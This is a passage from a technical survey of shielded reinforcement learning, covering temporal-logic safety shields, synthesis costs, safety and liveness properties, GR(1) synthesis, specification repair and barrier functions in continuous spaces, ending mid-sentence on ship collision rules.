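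The standard construction makes this worse. Alshiekh and colleagues send any behaviour outside the abstraction to a "paradise" state, from which the agent can no longer lose. This is reasonable for computing W, because a shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. But every action in the paradise state leads to another winning state, so a shield that follows the construction literally blocks nothing after the first mismatch. In the example, it would stop enforcing both the level limits and the valve timing at 96 litres, when the tank is about to overflow.

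Engineers can avoid this by treating entry into the paradise state as an alarm. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as braking, landing, or allowing only the safest available action. For the tank, the fallback could close the valve immediately. This would break the timing rule and wear out the valve, but the tank would not overflow. The proof does not cover the fallback, so the engineer has to justify it separately.

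### Costs: formula length and number of states

The double exponential bound on the monitor's size comes from two steps. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2022), a report on a contest between synthesis programs, describes them separately. A program can translate an LTL formula into a nondeterministic automaton in exponential time, but translating it into a deterministic automaton takes double exponential time.

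A nondeterministic automaton can guess how the run will continue, but a shield has to decide which actions are safe using only the past, so it needs a deterministic automaton. For safety formulas, the usual solution is to track the set of states the nondeterministic automaton could be in. If that automaton has k states, there are 2^k such sets, and k can itself be exponential in the length of the formula. According to the competition report, some algorithms avoid this step and work with nondeterministic automata directly.

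Numbers in a formula account for part of the computation time. *Reactive Synthesis from Extended Bounded Response LTL Specifications* (2020) studies a restricted form of LTL in which time limits appear as numbers. Deciding whether a suitable controller exists takes double exponential time in the worst case, but single exponential time if the formula contains no such numbers. Even without them, the bound on the automaton's size is on the order of 2 to the power n³ for a formula of length n, which is a 302-digit number when n = 10.

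The number of states in the game affects the computing time much less. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara et al., 2017) reports that a computer can solve a safety game in time proportional to the size of the game graph, so doubling the number of transitions only doubles the time. In the hand calculation for the tank, opening the valve has three possible outcomes and closing it has two, so the 600 pairs have at most 3,000 transitions.

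But the graph itself grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model. Thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion combinations, and each additional one doubles that number. For a short formula such as the tank's, most of the product's size comes from the environment, which has 100 levels, while the monitor has only six memory values. For a long list of rules, the monitor can be larger than the environment.

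Zhu and colleagues reduce the computation needed in practice by using binary decision diagrams, which describe large sets of states in compressed form. They compared this approach with one that lists every state and with two existing programs for general LTL. Listing the states beat the existing programs on small formulas, but the compressed version performed best overall. The worst-case bounds remain because some sets do not compress well.

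These costs arise before the agent starts. During a run, the shield updates its memory and looks up a list.

### The 2018 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five small simulated tasks.

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | Avoid walls | under 2 seconds | No violations, and learning tended to be faster |
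| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Avoid walls and the opponent | under 2 seconds | No violations; one version found the optimal path |
| Car driving around a block | Avoid walls | 2 seconds | Never crashed, and learned faster |
| Water tank | Level limits and valve timing | under 1 second | Reached the optimal policy much sooner |
| Pacman-like maze, 18 × 5 | Avoid the ghost | under 7 seconds | Cleared the maze from the first episode |

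The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, although its reward had risen. In the tank experiment, the agents without a shield also found the optimal policy but took longer than those with one.

The opponent experiment tested how the shield should respond to an unsafe proposal. The agent submitted either a single action or a ranked list of three, and the shield carried out the first safe one. With a list, the agent could learn about several actions in one step because it also updated its estimates for the rejected actions. The experiment also compared agents with and without a penalty for proposing unsafe actions. Only the agent with three ranked actions and no penalty found the optimal path, while the other shielded agents settled on longer routes. All the shielded agents were safe under the same specification, but the shield's design affected their performance.

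The experiments provide little evidence about temporal rules, because only the water tank's rule required memory of the past. An unsafe set could have expressed the rules for the two grids, the car and the maze. The 2017 version added another rule that required memory to the smaller grid, where the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The shield for this grid took 2 seconds to compute. In Seaquest, which the 2017 version used instead of the maze, shielding prevented all violations and did not change the agent's performance.

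The tests also did not cover obtaining a correct model, the hardest part of the method in practice. The researchers gave the grid-world shields an exact model of the environment. They acknowledge that the method's main drawback is that it needs some approximate model, but argue that this is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the state of the environment.

### Looking ahead in Atari games

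*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) addresses the case where no complete model is available. The rules of an Atari game are hidden inside its emulator, the program that imitates the original console. The researchers could run the emulator forwards from any state, but they had no list of its states and transitions from which to compute a winning region.

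The researchers wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games, such as not losing a life, not stepping out of bounds or not letting a gun overheat. Each property labelled states as safe or unsafe, so each one defined an unsafe set. They then ran agents trained with several leading algorithms from every possible random start of each game. All the agents violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties were satisfied by all of them. Some agents never died, which is hard for a human player, but every agent let the gun overheat in Assault.

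Before each move, one shield tries every sequence of actions of a fixed length in the emulator. It rules out an action if any continuation within that bound is unsafe, and the agent takes the remaining action it rates highest. With this shield, all agents satisfied the shallow properties, which are those whose violations always result from very recent actions. The shield also eliminated the remaining violations of some difficult properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs.

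The preprint of *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* reports that looking three steps ahead was enough for the simple properties. Looking much further soon requires too much computation, because an Atari controller has 18 possible actions, which gives 5,832 sequences of three actions and almost 1.9 million sequences of five. A short look-ahead can also detect a violation too late to prevent it. In Bowling, the throw that causes the ball to miss all the pins happens hundreds of frames before the miss.

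This shield does not provide the guarantee of the 2018 method, and it has the same weakness as any finite horizon without a safe ending. It also depends on a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which a physical machine cannot do. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the simulator with a model that the agent learns from experience. It also trains a backup policy to take over when the look-ahead predicts a violation. The shield is approximate because the learned model can be wrong, and the paper gives bounds on the probability of predicting a violation correctly.

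### Limits in 2025 and 2026

Könighofer and colleagues report in their 2025 review that the most advanced shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. A billion states correspond to only about 30 yes-or-no variables. A detailed model of a street with several cars easily exceeds that, so shields still depend on someone finding a small abstraction of the environment.

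The review lists other difficulties:

- The shield may not observe the exact state. Computing policies for such problems is hard and sometimes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. A cautious shield can still work by allowing only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations. If the tank's level sensor were accurate to 2 litres, for example, the agent could open the valve only at readings of 91 or less.
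- Several agents may have to act without a central controller. Most verification problems of this kind are undecidable, although researchers have built shields for some of them.
- Blocking actions can slow learning. Shields often speed it up, but unsafe states can also teach an agent something useful about its task, and a restrictive shield may keep it from discovering the best policy.

Early applications of shielding were mostly computer games, and Könighofer and colleagues describe the more recent work in robotics and autonomous driving as first steps. Newer tools make shields easier to build. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* generates the model of a grid world automatically, so users don't have to write or inspect it. This saves work and removes a source of mistakes for simulated grids, whose rules are already programmed.

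### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Researchers have also begun to enforce temporal rules on software agents controlled by a language model. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant specification language for verifying these agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates temporal rules into logic formulas and restricts the language model's output during generation so that the agent's actions obey them. The paper reports full conformance and no harmful outcomes on several benchmarks. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks a complete plan against temporal formulas before the agent carries it out. Both systems guarantee only that the agent follows the written rules, so the protection depends on the quality of those rules. Agent-C can use a language model to write them from a policy in ordinary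 language, while CaMeLoT extracts them from the user's request. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out this dependence in other systems that aim for deterministic protection but use a language model to write or apply the rules. If the model misreads the policy, the agent can obey every formula and still do what the policy was meant to prevent.

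## Can a guarantee say that something must eventually happen?

A parked car satisfies almost any list of safety rules, because it hits nothing, never enters a junction without stopping and never follows another vehicle too closely. If such rules are the only formal requirements, standing still forever is a correct solution. At the Aachen junctions, the agent with both safety checks caused no collisions but usually failed to reach its goal. To rule out standing still forever, an engineer has to add a requirement such as F(at destination), which means that the car must eventually arrive.

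### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines the two kinds of requirement exactly. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states, and if a program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property P is a set of runs. Here α is a finite beginning of a run, and αβ is the run that continues α with β.

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ lies outside P for every β. This α is the bad prefix from the stop-sign example.
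- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has at least one continuation β such that αβ lies in P.

Serving requests in the order they arrive is a safety property, and serving every request eventually is a liveness property. F(at destination) is also a liveness property, because however long the car has been parked, it could still reach its destination. The only property that is both a safety and a liveness property is the trivial one that every run satisfies.

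The liveness definition allows any sequence of states as a continuation, including sequences that the machine can't produce. A drone with an empty battery will never reach its destination, but this follows from the model of the drone, not from the formula.

Many useful requirements mix the two kinds. The strong "until" version of the stop rule, for example, is the conjunction of the weak "until", a safety property, and F(stop), a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property splits in this way:

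1. Let P̄ be the set of all runs that have no bad prefix for P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P.
2. Let L be the set of all runs except those that lie in P̄ but not in P. A run then lies in P exactly when it lies in both P̄ and L.
3. L is a liveness property. If a finite beginning is a bad prefix for P, all its continuations lie outside P̄ and therefore in L. If it is not, some continuation lies in P and therefore in L.

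A computer can split many specifications into their safety and liveness parts. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, use Büchi automata, finite machines that accept an infinite run if it passes through marked states infinitely often. For a deterministic automaton, a program deletes every state from which no marked state is reachable, then marks all the remaining states. The result is a monitor for the safety part.

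The safety and liveness parts need different proofs. A safety proof shows that some condition holds at every step, as in the induction for verified actions. A liveness proof needs a quantity that falls as the run progresses and cannot fall forever.

### Why a shield can't force the car to leave

A shield approves or blocks each action based on the run so far. Suppose a car can wait or drive off, and its specification is F(at destination). Waiting any finite number of steps before driving off is acceptable. A shield that allows all these runs has to allow waiting at every step, so it also allows the car to wait forever. To exclude that run, the shield would have to forbid waiting at some step, which would also forbid acceptable runs in which the car leaves later.

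A shield can keep the destination within reach. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before it arrives. If hovering uses charge and the drone can neither land nor recharge on the way, the battery acts as a deadline, and the shield eventually allows only the route to the destination. If the drone can land and switch off its motors, it can stay there forever and still have enough charge for the trip.

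Könighofer and colleagues note that keeping the goal reachable can be enough if the agent is ε-greedy, meaning that it takes a random action with a small probability ε at each step. With ε = 0.1 and a choice between waiting and driving off, the car has at least a 5 per cent chance of driving off at each step. The chance that it is still waiting is at most 0.6 per cent after 100 steps and approaches zero over time. This probabilistic guarantee no longer holds if the engineer switches off random exploration after training. On a longer journey, the agent may have to find a complete route by chance, which can take far too long to be useful.

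### Adding a deadline

"Reach the charger within ten steps" is a safety property, like the rule that a car must restore its gap within three seconds, so a shield can enforce it.

Suppose a warehouse robot is six cells from its charger. In each step it can wait or drive, and driving moves it two cells on a dry floor but only one on a wet floor. The monitor stores k, the number of steps left. The winning region contains every pair (d, k) with d ≤ k, where d is the distance to the charger in cells, because the floor may be wet all the way. Waiting uses up a step without reducing d, so the shield allows it only if d ≤ k − 1. With ten steps left, the robot can wait four times before the shield makes it drive. If the floor is dry on its first move, the robot is then four cells away with five steps left, so it may wait once more.

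The counter makes the model larger. It needs ten values for the steps left and one to record that the robot has arrived, so a model with 10,000 states grows to as many as 110,000. Könighofer and colleagues mention a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. With steps of 0.04 seconds, that is 45,000 steps, and the same model would grow to about 450 million states. A coarser clock needs fewer values, but it must round the remaining time down to keep the guarantee.

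The engineer also has to choose the deadline. A long deadline lets the robot take longer than it needs, while a short one may be impossible to meet in the worst case. For a car that has to give way at a junction, no deadline can be guaranteed if the model allows an endless stream of traffic.

### Reaching a target while avoiding danger

A reach-avoid specification requires the system to reach a target set and to stay out of an unsafe set until it does:

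¬(in unsafe set) U (in target set).

The formula doesn't restrict what the system does after it reaches the target set. If the run continues beyond that point, the engineer should choose a set in which the system can remain safe, such as a control invariant set.

To find the states from which the agent can succeed, a computer starts with the target set, which must not overlap the unsafe set, and works outwards:

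R₀ = the target set

R_{k+1} consists of R_k and every state s outside the unsafe set for which some action a puts g(s, a, w) in R_k for every w in W.

This procedure adds states from which the agent can guarantee reaching the target, whereas the fixed-point procedure for safe sets removes states from which the agent cannot guarantee staying safe.

Let r(s) be the smallest k for which s lies in R_k. It is the number of steps the agent needs in the worst case if it acts as well as possible. A check can now approve an action only if

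r(g(s, a, w)) ≤ r(s) − 1 for every w in W.

Because r is a whole number and never negative, a run that starts with r = 12 reaches the target in at most 12 steps. A liveness proof needs a falling quantity like r, which also makes progress checkable at every step. Tracking r requires no extra counter, because the current state determines it.

The measure has to count steps along a safe route. A robot may be two metres from its target but have to drive ten metres around a wall, moving away from the target at first. A check based on straight-line distance would block the only route.

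In a continuous space, the measure must also fall by some minimum amount at each step. A car that halves its remaining distance at each step keeps getting closer but never arrives. If the distance starts at 50 m and falls by at least 0.5 m per step, the car arrives within 100 steps.

The strict check leaves the agent little to learn, since it forbids every pause and detour. An engineer can relax it by allowing, say, 20 steps in which r stays the same. The run that starts with r = 12 then takes at most 32 steps, but the monitor has to count the pauses.

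### Again and again

At the junction with endless traffic, no action is certain to reduce r. The car can promise to cross only if the engineer assumes that the traffic leaves a gap from time to time. GR(1) specifications, short for General Reactivity of rank 1, combine assumptions and promises of this kind. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, write them as

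(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF p_m) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF q_n).

GF p means that p happens again and again without end. The p's are assumptions about the environment, and the q's are the system's guarantees. For a shuttle bus whose route crosses the junction, the formula could be

GF(gap in the traffic) → (GF(at the station) ∧ GF(at the airport)).

A full specification also includes starting conditions and step-by-step safety rules for both sides.

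GR(1) specifications avoid the doubly exponential complexity of general formulas in linear temporal logic. Bloem and colleagues solve GR(1) games in on the order of m·n·N² symbolic steps, where m and n are the numbers of assumptions and guarantees and N is the number of states. Each symbolic step finds the states that can lead into a given set. With two assumptions, three guarantees and 1,000 states, the bound is on the order of six million steps.

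The restricted form reduces the work because the program doesn't have to build a deterministic automaton from a long formula. The engineer instead writes each p and q as a condition on the current state, and adds a small deterministic monitor where a condition depends on the past.

The resulting strategy pursues q₁, then q₂ and so on, and starts again after q_n. For each goal, it uses a measure of remaining distance similar to r. At every step, either the measure falls or the system waits while one of the p's is false. The system can make progress once that p becomes true, and if that p stays false forever, the assumption has failed, so the whole formula is true.

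The number of states, N, can still become very large because it includes the states of every monitor. GR(1) also can't express some combinations, such as two separate promises that each depend on a different assumption. Bloem and colleagues argue that GR(1) is still enough for many practical designs. Their examples include an industrial bus arbiter, the part of a chip that decides which component may use a shared connection.

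### Satisfying the formula by breaking the assumption

An "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so an agent can satisfy it without doing its task by making the "if" part false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) demonstrates this in a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the two rows on the left and right, so a robot can change rows only in the middle. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The specification assumes that a second robot keeps visiting the other two corners.

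The researchers gave this problem to slugs, an existing synthesis program. In the strategy it produced, the controlled robot waits until the other robot has moved to the upper row, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The other robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption fails and the specification requires nothing more of the controlled robot. If the other robot doesn't move at the start, the controlled robot stops in the middle passage and stays there. Both outcomes satisfy the specification.

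Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement that the other robot must always have some way to fulfil its assumption. With their algorithm, the two robots let each other pass and both keep visiting their corners. The algorithm nests four fixed-point computations instead of the usual three, but the computation it needs still grows with the square of the number of states. An engineer could not add this requirement to the formula, because it concerns which futures remain possible rather than what happens in a single run. The guarantee still depends on the other robot using the opportunities it gets.

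The same loophole can be dangerous when the environment includes a person. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* describes a flight controller that could meet its specification by adding forces that make the pilot violate an assumption.

An assumption can also fail without any action by the system. *Robustness in the presence of liveness* synthesises a controller for five dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which neighbours at a round table share forks and can't eat at the same time. When philosopher 1 broke an assumption by always being hungry, the controller let philosophers 1 and 3 eat forever while the other three starved. If philosophers 3 and 4 had taken turns, only two would have starved. Both outcomes satisfy the GR(1) formula equally, because the assumption has failed.

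### Repairing a specification during the run

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, try to restore a useful specification after an assumption fails. Their method works as follows:

1. A synthesis program computes the winning region of the GR(1) game, and the shield blocks actions that would leave it.
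2. A checker compares the run with the assumptions. When it finds a violation, it pauses the agent.
3. A logic-based learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened.
4. The synthesis program tests whether the system can still keep all its guarantees. If not, it produces a strategy with which the environment could force a violation, and the learning program uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees.
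5. The synthesis program builds a new shield, and the agent continues.

One test was a simulated mine with a pump. The pump must run after high water but stay off after methane, which could explode. The original specification assumed that the two never occur together, but they did in the deployment environment. The repaired rule requires pumping only if there is high water and no methane. The agents trained for 200,000 steps, with ten repetitions. Their reward depended on electricity prices, switching costs and the water level.

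| Controller in the changed mine | Runs that obeyed the repaired rules | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent, no shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent, unrepaired shield | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | 100% | −765 |

The unrepaired shield enforced both original rules when it could and let the agent act freely when the rules conflicted. Repair restored full compliance and reduced reward only slightly. The learning agent did much better than the fixed controller that obeyed the same rules.

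The second test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which the submarine's oxygen normally falls by one unit per step. In the changed version, it fell by two units per step once it had dropped to 48 of 64. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every run with the original shield and in none with the adaptive shield. The average reward with the adaptive shield was 59, compared with 76 for a shield that the researchers had repaired in advance, but with only five repetitions this difference is within the experimental uncertainty. The repair kept the oxygen rule and dropped the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels.

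The full specification already described the faster oxygen loss, along with assumptions that it would never begin. The repair only had to delete one of those assumptions, so the test doesn't show that the method can discover an effect its designers didn't foresee.

The shield also doesn't enforce liveness. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the agent can still achieve the goals from every state it visits, as long as the assumptions hold, but a Seaquest agent could surface for oxygen on time and ignore the divers forever. They therefore measured success in Seaquest only by whether the agent followed the oxygen rule, and in the mine only by whether it followed the step-by-step pump rules. An engineer who needs the goals enforced could let the agent act freely for a fixed number of steps, then switch to the synthesised strategy until the agent reaches the next goal.

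Liveness assumptions raise a related problem, because no finite run can refute them. In the mine example, the researchers added the goal that high water must always eventually go down. This is impossible if methane never clears, so they also assumed that two methane-free steps in a row occur infinitely often. The checker can warn that such a pair of steps is long overdue, but it can't establish a violation.

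Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a finite model and that repairs can be slow for large specifications. Pausing for a repair is harmless in a game, but a car on a motorway would need a fail-safe controller in the meantime. The procedure may also weaken safety rules, as it did with the pumping rule, where someone had to judge that running the pump in methane was worse than leaving the water high.

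### Turning the formula into a reward

An engineer can reward the agent for satisfying a formula instead of enforcing it. Krasowski and colleagues describe two such rewards. One is the formula's robustness, a number that measures how clearly a run satisfies or violates the formula. The other comes from an automaton built from the formula, which gives rewards as the agent makes progress. Some algorithms provably converge to a policy that satisfies the formula as well as possible.

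A reward can favour arrival over waiting, which a shield for F(at destination) can't do. But it also puts safety and progress on the same scale. Suppose arriving is worth 100 points, a collision costs 1,000 and standing still is worth nothing. If crossing the junction leads to a collision with probability p and otherwise to arrival, its expected value is

100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p.

The agent does better by crossing than by waiting whenever p is below about 9 per cent. If the engineer raises the penalty to a million points, crossing is better only when p is below about 1 in 10,000. An agent that can't get p that low scores highest by staying parked.

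Rewards of this kind are therefore only soft constraints. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a reward may omit a detail that the agent can exploit, and that an agent may learn to act safely but ignore its task. Georgescu and colleagues tested two algorithms that limit harm during optimisation. In the mine, both obeyed the rules during training, but after the environment changed they did so in only about 1 per cent of runs. In Seaquest, both always kept enough oxygen but earned only about 20 points, a third of the adaptive shield's score.

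An engineer can combine the approaches by shielding the safety part of a specification and rewarding the liveness part. The agent then can't trade safety for speed, because the shield blocks unsafe actions regardless of their reward. Rewarding the agent for reaching a goal doesn't guarantee that it will, so a goal it must reach, such as landing before the battery is empty, still needs a deadline or a check on the remaining distance.

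## How do temporal rules carry over to continuous spaces?

The shield for the water tank is a finite table of levels, valve histories and allowed actions. A real car can't have such a table, because there are infinitely many distances between 17 and 18 m and infinitely many accelerations between gentle and full braking. A computer therefore can't solve the safety game by listing every state and action. The monitor automaton doesn't have this problem, since the stop-sign counter needs only four values in a continuous world too.

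Engineers can divide the space into finitely many cells, turn the formula into barrier functions, or give the agent a short list of manoeuvres and check each one when it is needed.

### A grid in place of the real system

A finite abstraction replaces each continuous state with the grid cell that contains it. For a car, one cell might hold all states with a distance of 17 to 18 m and a speed of 9 to 10 m/s. Shield synthesis then works on cells as it did on whole litres of water. A proof on the grid holds for the real system if the abstraction meets two conditions:

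1. It counts a cell as safe only if every state in the cell is safe.
2. It lists a transition from cell μ to cell μ′ under action a whenever g(s, a, w) lies in μ′ for some state s in μ and some disturbance w in W.

At run time, the shield looks up the cell containing the current state and permits only the actions allowed in that cell. If the cell is in the winning region, these actions lead only to winning cells on the grid. By condition 2, the real next state lies in one of those cells, so by induction a run that starts in the winning region is still there each time the agent makes a decision. To cover the time between decisions, the engineer also has to check the states that the machine passes through.

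A temporal rule adds the monitor's memory to each cell. If a predicate such as "standing at the line" is true in one part of a cell and false in another, the abstraction has to include both possible memory updates, and the opponent in the game picks the worse one.

A grid for six variables with 100 cells per dimension again has 10¹² cells, and each additional memory value adds another copy of the grid. At one byte per cell, enough to mark which of eight actions are allowed, the six-dimensional table would take up a terabyte. The number of actions also has to be small, because the procedure tests every action in every cell.

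### When no grid works

Superfluous transitions don't invalidate the proof, but they can make the shield useless. Suppose the car in front of the wall can brake at 5 m/s², and each cell is 1 m long and 1 m/s wide. If the car is 5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 0.5 m/s, it can stop within 2.5 cm. It is then 4.975 m from the wall, in the cell from 4 to 5 m, which also includes speeds of up to 1 m/s.

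The abstraction records only the cell, so the opponent may continue from any state in it, including 4 m and 0.5 m/s. Braking from there takes the car into the cell from 3 to 4 m. After six such rounds, the car on the grid has hit the wall. The same argument removes every cell from the winning region, however far from the wall, so the region is empty even though the real car is in no danger. Smaller cells only increase the number of rounds.

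*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) changes the coordinates before drawing the grid. According to the paper, in extreme cases no grid in the original space gives a working strategy, but a simple grid in the new coordinates does. For the car, the engineer can replace the distance with h = d − v²/(2b), the barrier function from the braking example. Full braking leaves h unchanged, so a car with h between 3 and 4 m stays in that range until it stops. Every cell with h ≥ 0 is then safe.

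The paper shows that the shield's guarantees carry over to the original system. The engineer still has to find suitable coordinates. In the car example, the coordinates come from a barrier function that already solved the problem without a grid.

### Shields from simulated motion

Condition 2 is hard to establish when the motion is complicated. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) studies systems whose state changes continuously but also jumps, as a ball's velocity does when it hits the ground. For such systems, computing exactly which cells an action can reach is undecidable. The researchers therefore simulate the motion from evenly spaced starting points in each cell and record where the runs end.

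In their main example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing. The player can hit it every 0.1 seconds, but a hit works only when the ball is at least 4 m high, and each bounce removes a random 3 to 15 per cent of its speed. The ball counts as dead when it is within 1 cm of the ground and moving at no more than 1 m/s. The penalty is 1 point for a hit and 1,000 for a dead ball. An agent that learned from these penalties alone needed about 48 hits in two minutes, but its strategy was unsafe despite the large penalty for a dead ball.

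Sampling removes the hard guarantee, because the shield may allow a dangerous action if a state between the sample points leads to a losing cell that no simulated run reaches. Brorholt and colleagues therefore claim only statistical safety. In their tests, which included two industrial systems, a moderate number of samples was enough to achieve it. But a pattern with four values per variable has 16 starting points per cell in two dimensions and 4,096 in six. The grid with 10¹² cells would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ simulations per action.

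In these tests, agents trained with the shield did better than agents given it only after training. In the motorway lane-change study, adding the safety layer after training had worked as well as training with it.

*Uppaal Coshy* (2025) automates this kind of synthesis and lets the user choose a different cell size for each dimension, which the earlier method did not allow. The ball's height ranges over 10 m and its velocity over 28 m/s. Cells of 0.01 m by 0.01 m/s would produce a grid of 2.8 million cells, and increasing the velocity step to 0.1 m/s would reduce this to 280,000. Brorholt and colleagues define safety as a set of states, so their method would need added memory values or a clock to handle a temporal rule, which would increase the number of cells again.

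*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids the grid. It extends linear temporal logic with variables that take real values, so that a rule can read

(v₁ > 2.5) → X(v₂ > v₁).

In a continuous space, a temporal rule can require, for example, that if v₁ exceeds 2.5 now, v₂ must be larger than v₁ at the next step. The shield works with these inequalities directly. The paper's aim is a realisable shield, one that always has an allowed action to offer. The formulas must also describe how the machine moves, so they are harder to solve when the motion is complicated.

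### Robustness values

In signal temporal logic, each predicate has the form p(s) ≥ 0, and p(s) is its margin. The robustness value extends this margin to whole formulas.

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| p(s) ≥ 0 | p(s) at time t |
| not φ | the robustness of φ with the opposite sign |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G φ | the smallest value of φ from t onwards |
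| F φ | the largest value of φ from t onwards |

A run satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. Conventions differ for a result of exactly zero.

A run with distances of 5, 4, 2.5 and 3 m has margins of 3, 2, 0.5 and 1 m under the rule "the distance is above 2 m at all times". G takes the smallest margin, so the robustness is 0.5 m. For the rule "the distance is above 2 m at some time", F takes the largest, so the robustness is 3 m.

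The robustness is computed only from the measurements, so the distance might have dropped below 2 m between them. It can also depend on the choice of units. Suppose the rule also limits the speed to 10 m/s and the car reaches 9.8 m/s. The distance margin is 0.5 m and the speed margin is 0.2 m/s, so the robustness is the smaller number, 0.2. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour, the speed margin becomes 0.72 and the robustness is 0.5, the distance margin.

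Krasowski allows other definitions, as long as the number is zero or more exactly when the run satisfies the formula. In one of her experiments, a run that broke the rule for evading an obstacle scored −1, and every other run was scored on how close the robot came to its goal and how quickly.

### Barriers that change with the task

A robustness value measures how well an existing run satisfies a formula. To prevent violations, an engineer can turn the formula's predicates into barrier functions, which limit the agent's next action.

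*Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019) uses barrier functions that depend on the current state of an automaton that monitors the formula. A program translates the formula into this automaton, whose transitions carry predicates. Some transitions lead to a trap state, from which the formula can never become true. In each automaton state, the method uses barrier functions to prevent those transitions.

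In the worked example, a robot has to visit region c and then region a or b. Until it visits c, two barriers keep it out of a and b. Then the automaton changes state and the barriers disappear. The method also uses a control Lyapunov function, which has to decrease over time and pulls the robot towards the nearest region where it would make progress on the task. If this pull conflicts with a barrier, the barrier takes precedence.

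The logic has no clock. It also leaves out the "always" operator so that every formula has a matching automaton, but it can still impose a constraint throughout a task, for example "stay in the channel until the last goal".

Li and Belta tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that had to visit one of two goals and then a third without leaving a channel. With the barriers, the robot never left the channel during learning. In 20 test runs where every agent had barriers, the agents trained with barriers succeeded more often. Some agents trained without them had learned to drive around obstacles outside the channel, which the barriers prevented in the tests.

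The pull towards the goals sped up early learning but made it less steady. Some goals lay outside the channel, and a robot that followed only the pull and the barriers got stuck at the edge. The agent learned that it could go to the other goal instead. The guarantee did not cover two moving obstacles, because the barriers had no model of their motion. The agent was only rewarded for keeping its distance from them.

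### Barriers with deadlines

A barrier function can also include a deadline. Suppose a robot is 12 m from a charger, can drive at 2 m/s and has to arrive within 15 seconds. The function

b = time left − time needed

has the value 15 − 12/2 = 9 s. The states with b ≥ 0 form a disc around the charger that shrinks as the deadline approaches. While the robot stands still, b falls by one second per second. When b reaches zero, the robot has to drive straight to the charger at full speed. The warehouse robot's condition d ≤ k works in the same way on a grid. The barrier condition gains a term for the passing of time:

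(∂b/∂s) · f(s, a) + ∂b/∂t ≥ −α(b),

where f is the velocity of the state.

Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use such functions for formulas in signal temporal logic. Their method covers "always", "eventually" and "until" with finite time limits, and an "always" or "eventually" may contain one further operator of these two kinds. The finite limits make every formula a safety property. One of their formulas is

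G[0,210] F[0,90] (at charger 1 ∨ at charger 2).

It requires the robot to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps.

The method first looks for an order of visits that meets all deadlines. It then computes a barrier function for each visit, including the travel time for all earlier visits, and enforces the most urgent one. The calculation assumes the worst case. In the example, a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s reduces the robot's usable speed to 1.5 m/s, so b drops from 9 to 7 seconds. If the charger can also drive away at 0.5 m/s, the robot has to plan for 19.5 m instead of 12 m, and b drops to 2 seconds.

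This requires strong assumptions:

- The robot can move in any direction immediately, which a car or a ship can't do.
- It knows where the targets are now and how fast they can move, though not where they will go.
- It starts in a state from which it can meet all deadlines.

Even so, the robot's speed limit sometimes makes the barrier condition impossible to satisfy. The optimiser may then relax the condition by ε. With α(b) = γb, Yüksel and colleagues prove that b never falls below −ε/γ, and they interpret this as a maximum delay of ε/γ time steps. With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, for example, the robot could be five steps late. The theorem doesn't limit ε, so an engineer can't use it to calculate the longest delay in advance.

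In simulation, the robot satisfied the charger formula at a rate of 99.56 per cent throughout learning. The rate was 95.2 per cent in a harder task, where the robot also had to find two randomly moving targets within set time windows and stay ten steps at each. The violations were mainly late arrivals, which may not matter if the robot has some charge left. But the robot still failed about one episode in 21, so the method does not give a hard guarantee for the original formula. Both agents earned less reward than an unconstrained agent because they had to interrupt their main task.

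### Collision rules at sea

A third method keeps the continuous world and limits the agent to a short list of manoeuvres. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, used it to make a simulated container ship obey the international collision regulations, known as COLREGS. They considered two motor vessels in open water and covered three kinds of encounter:

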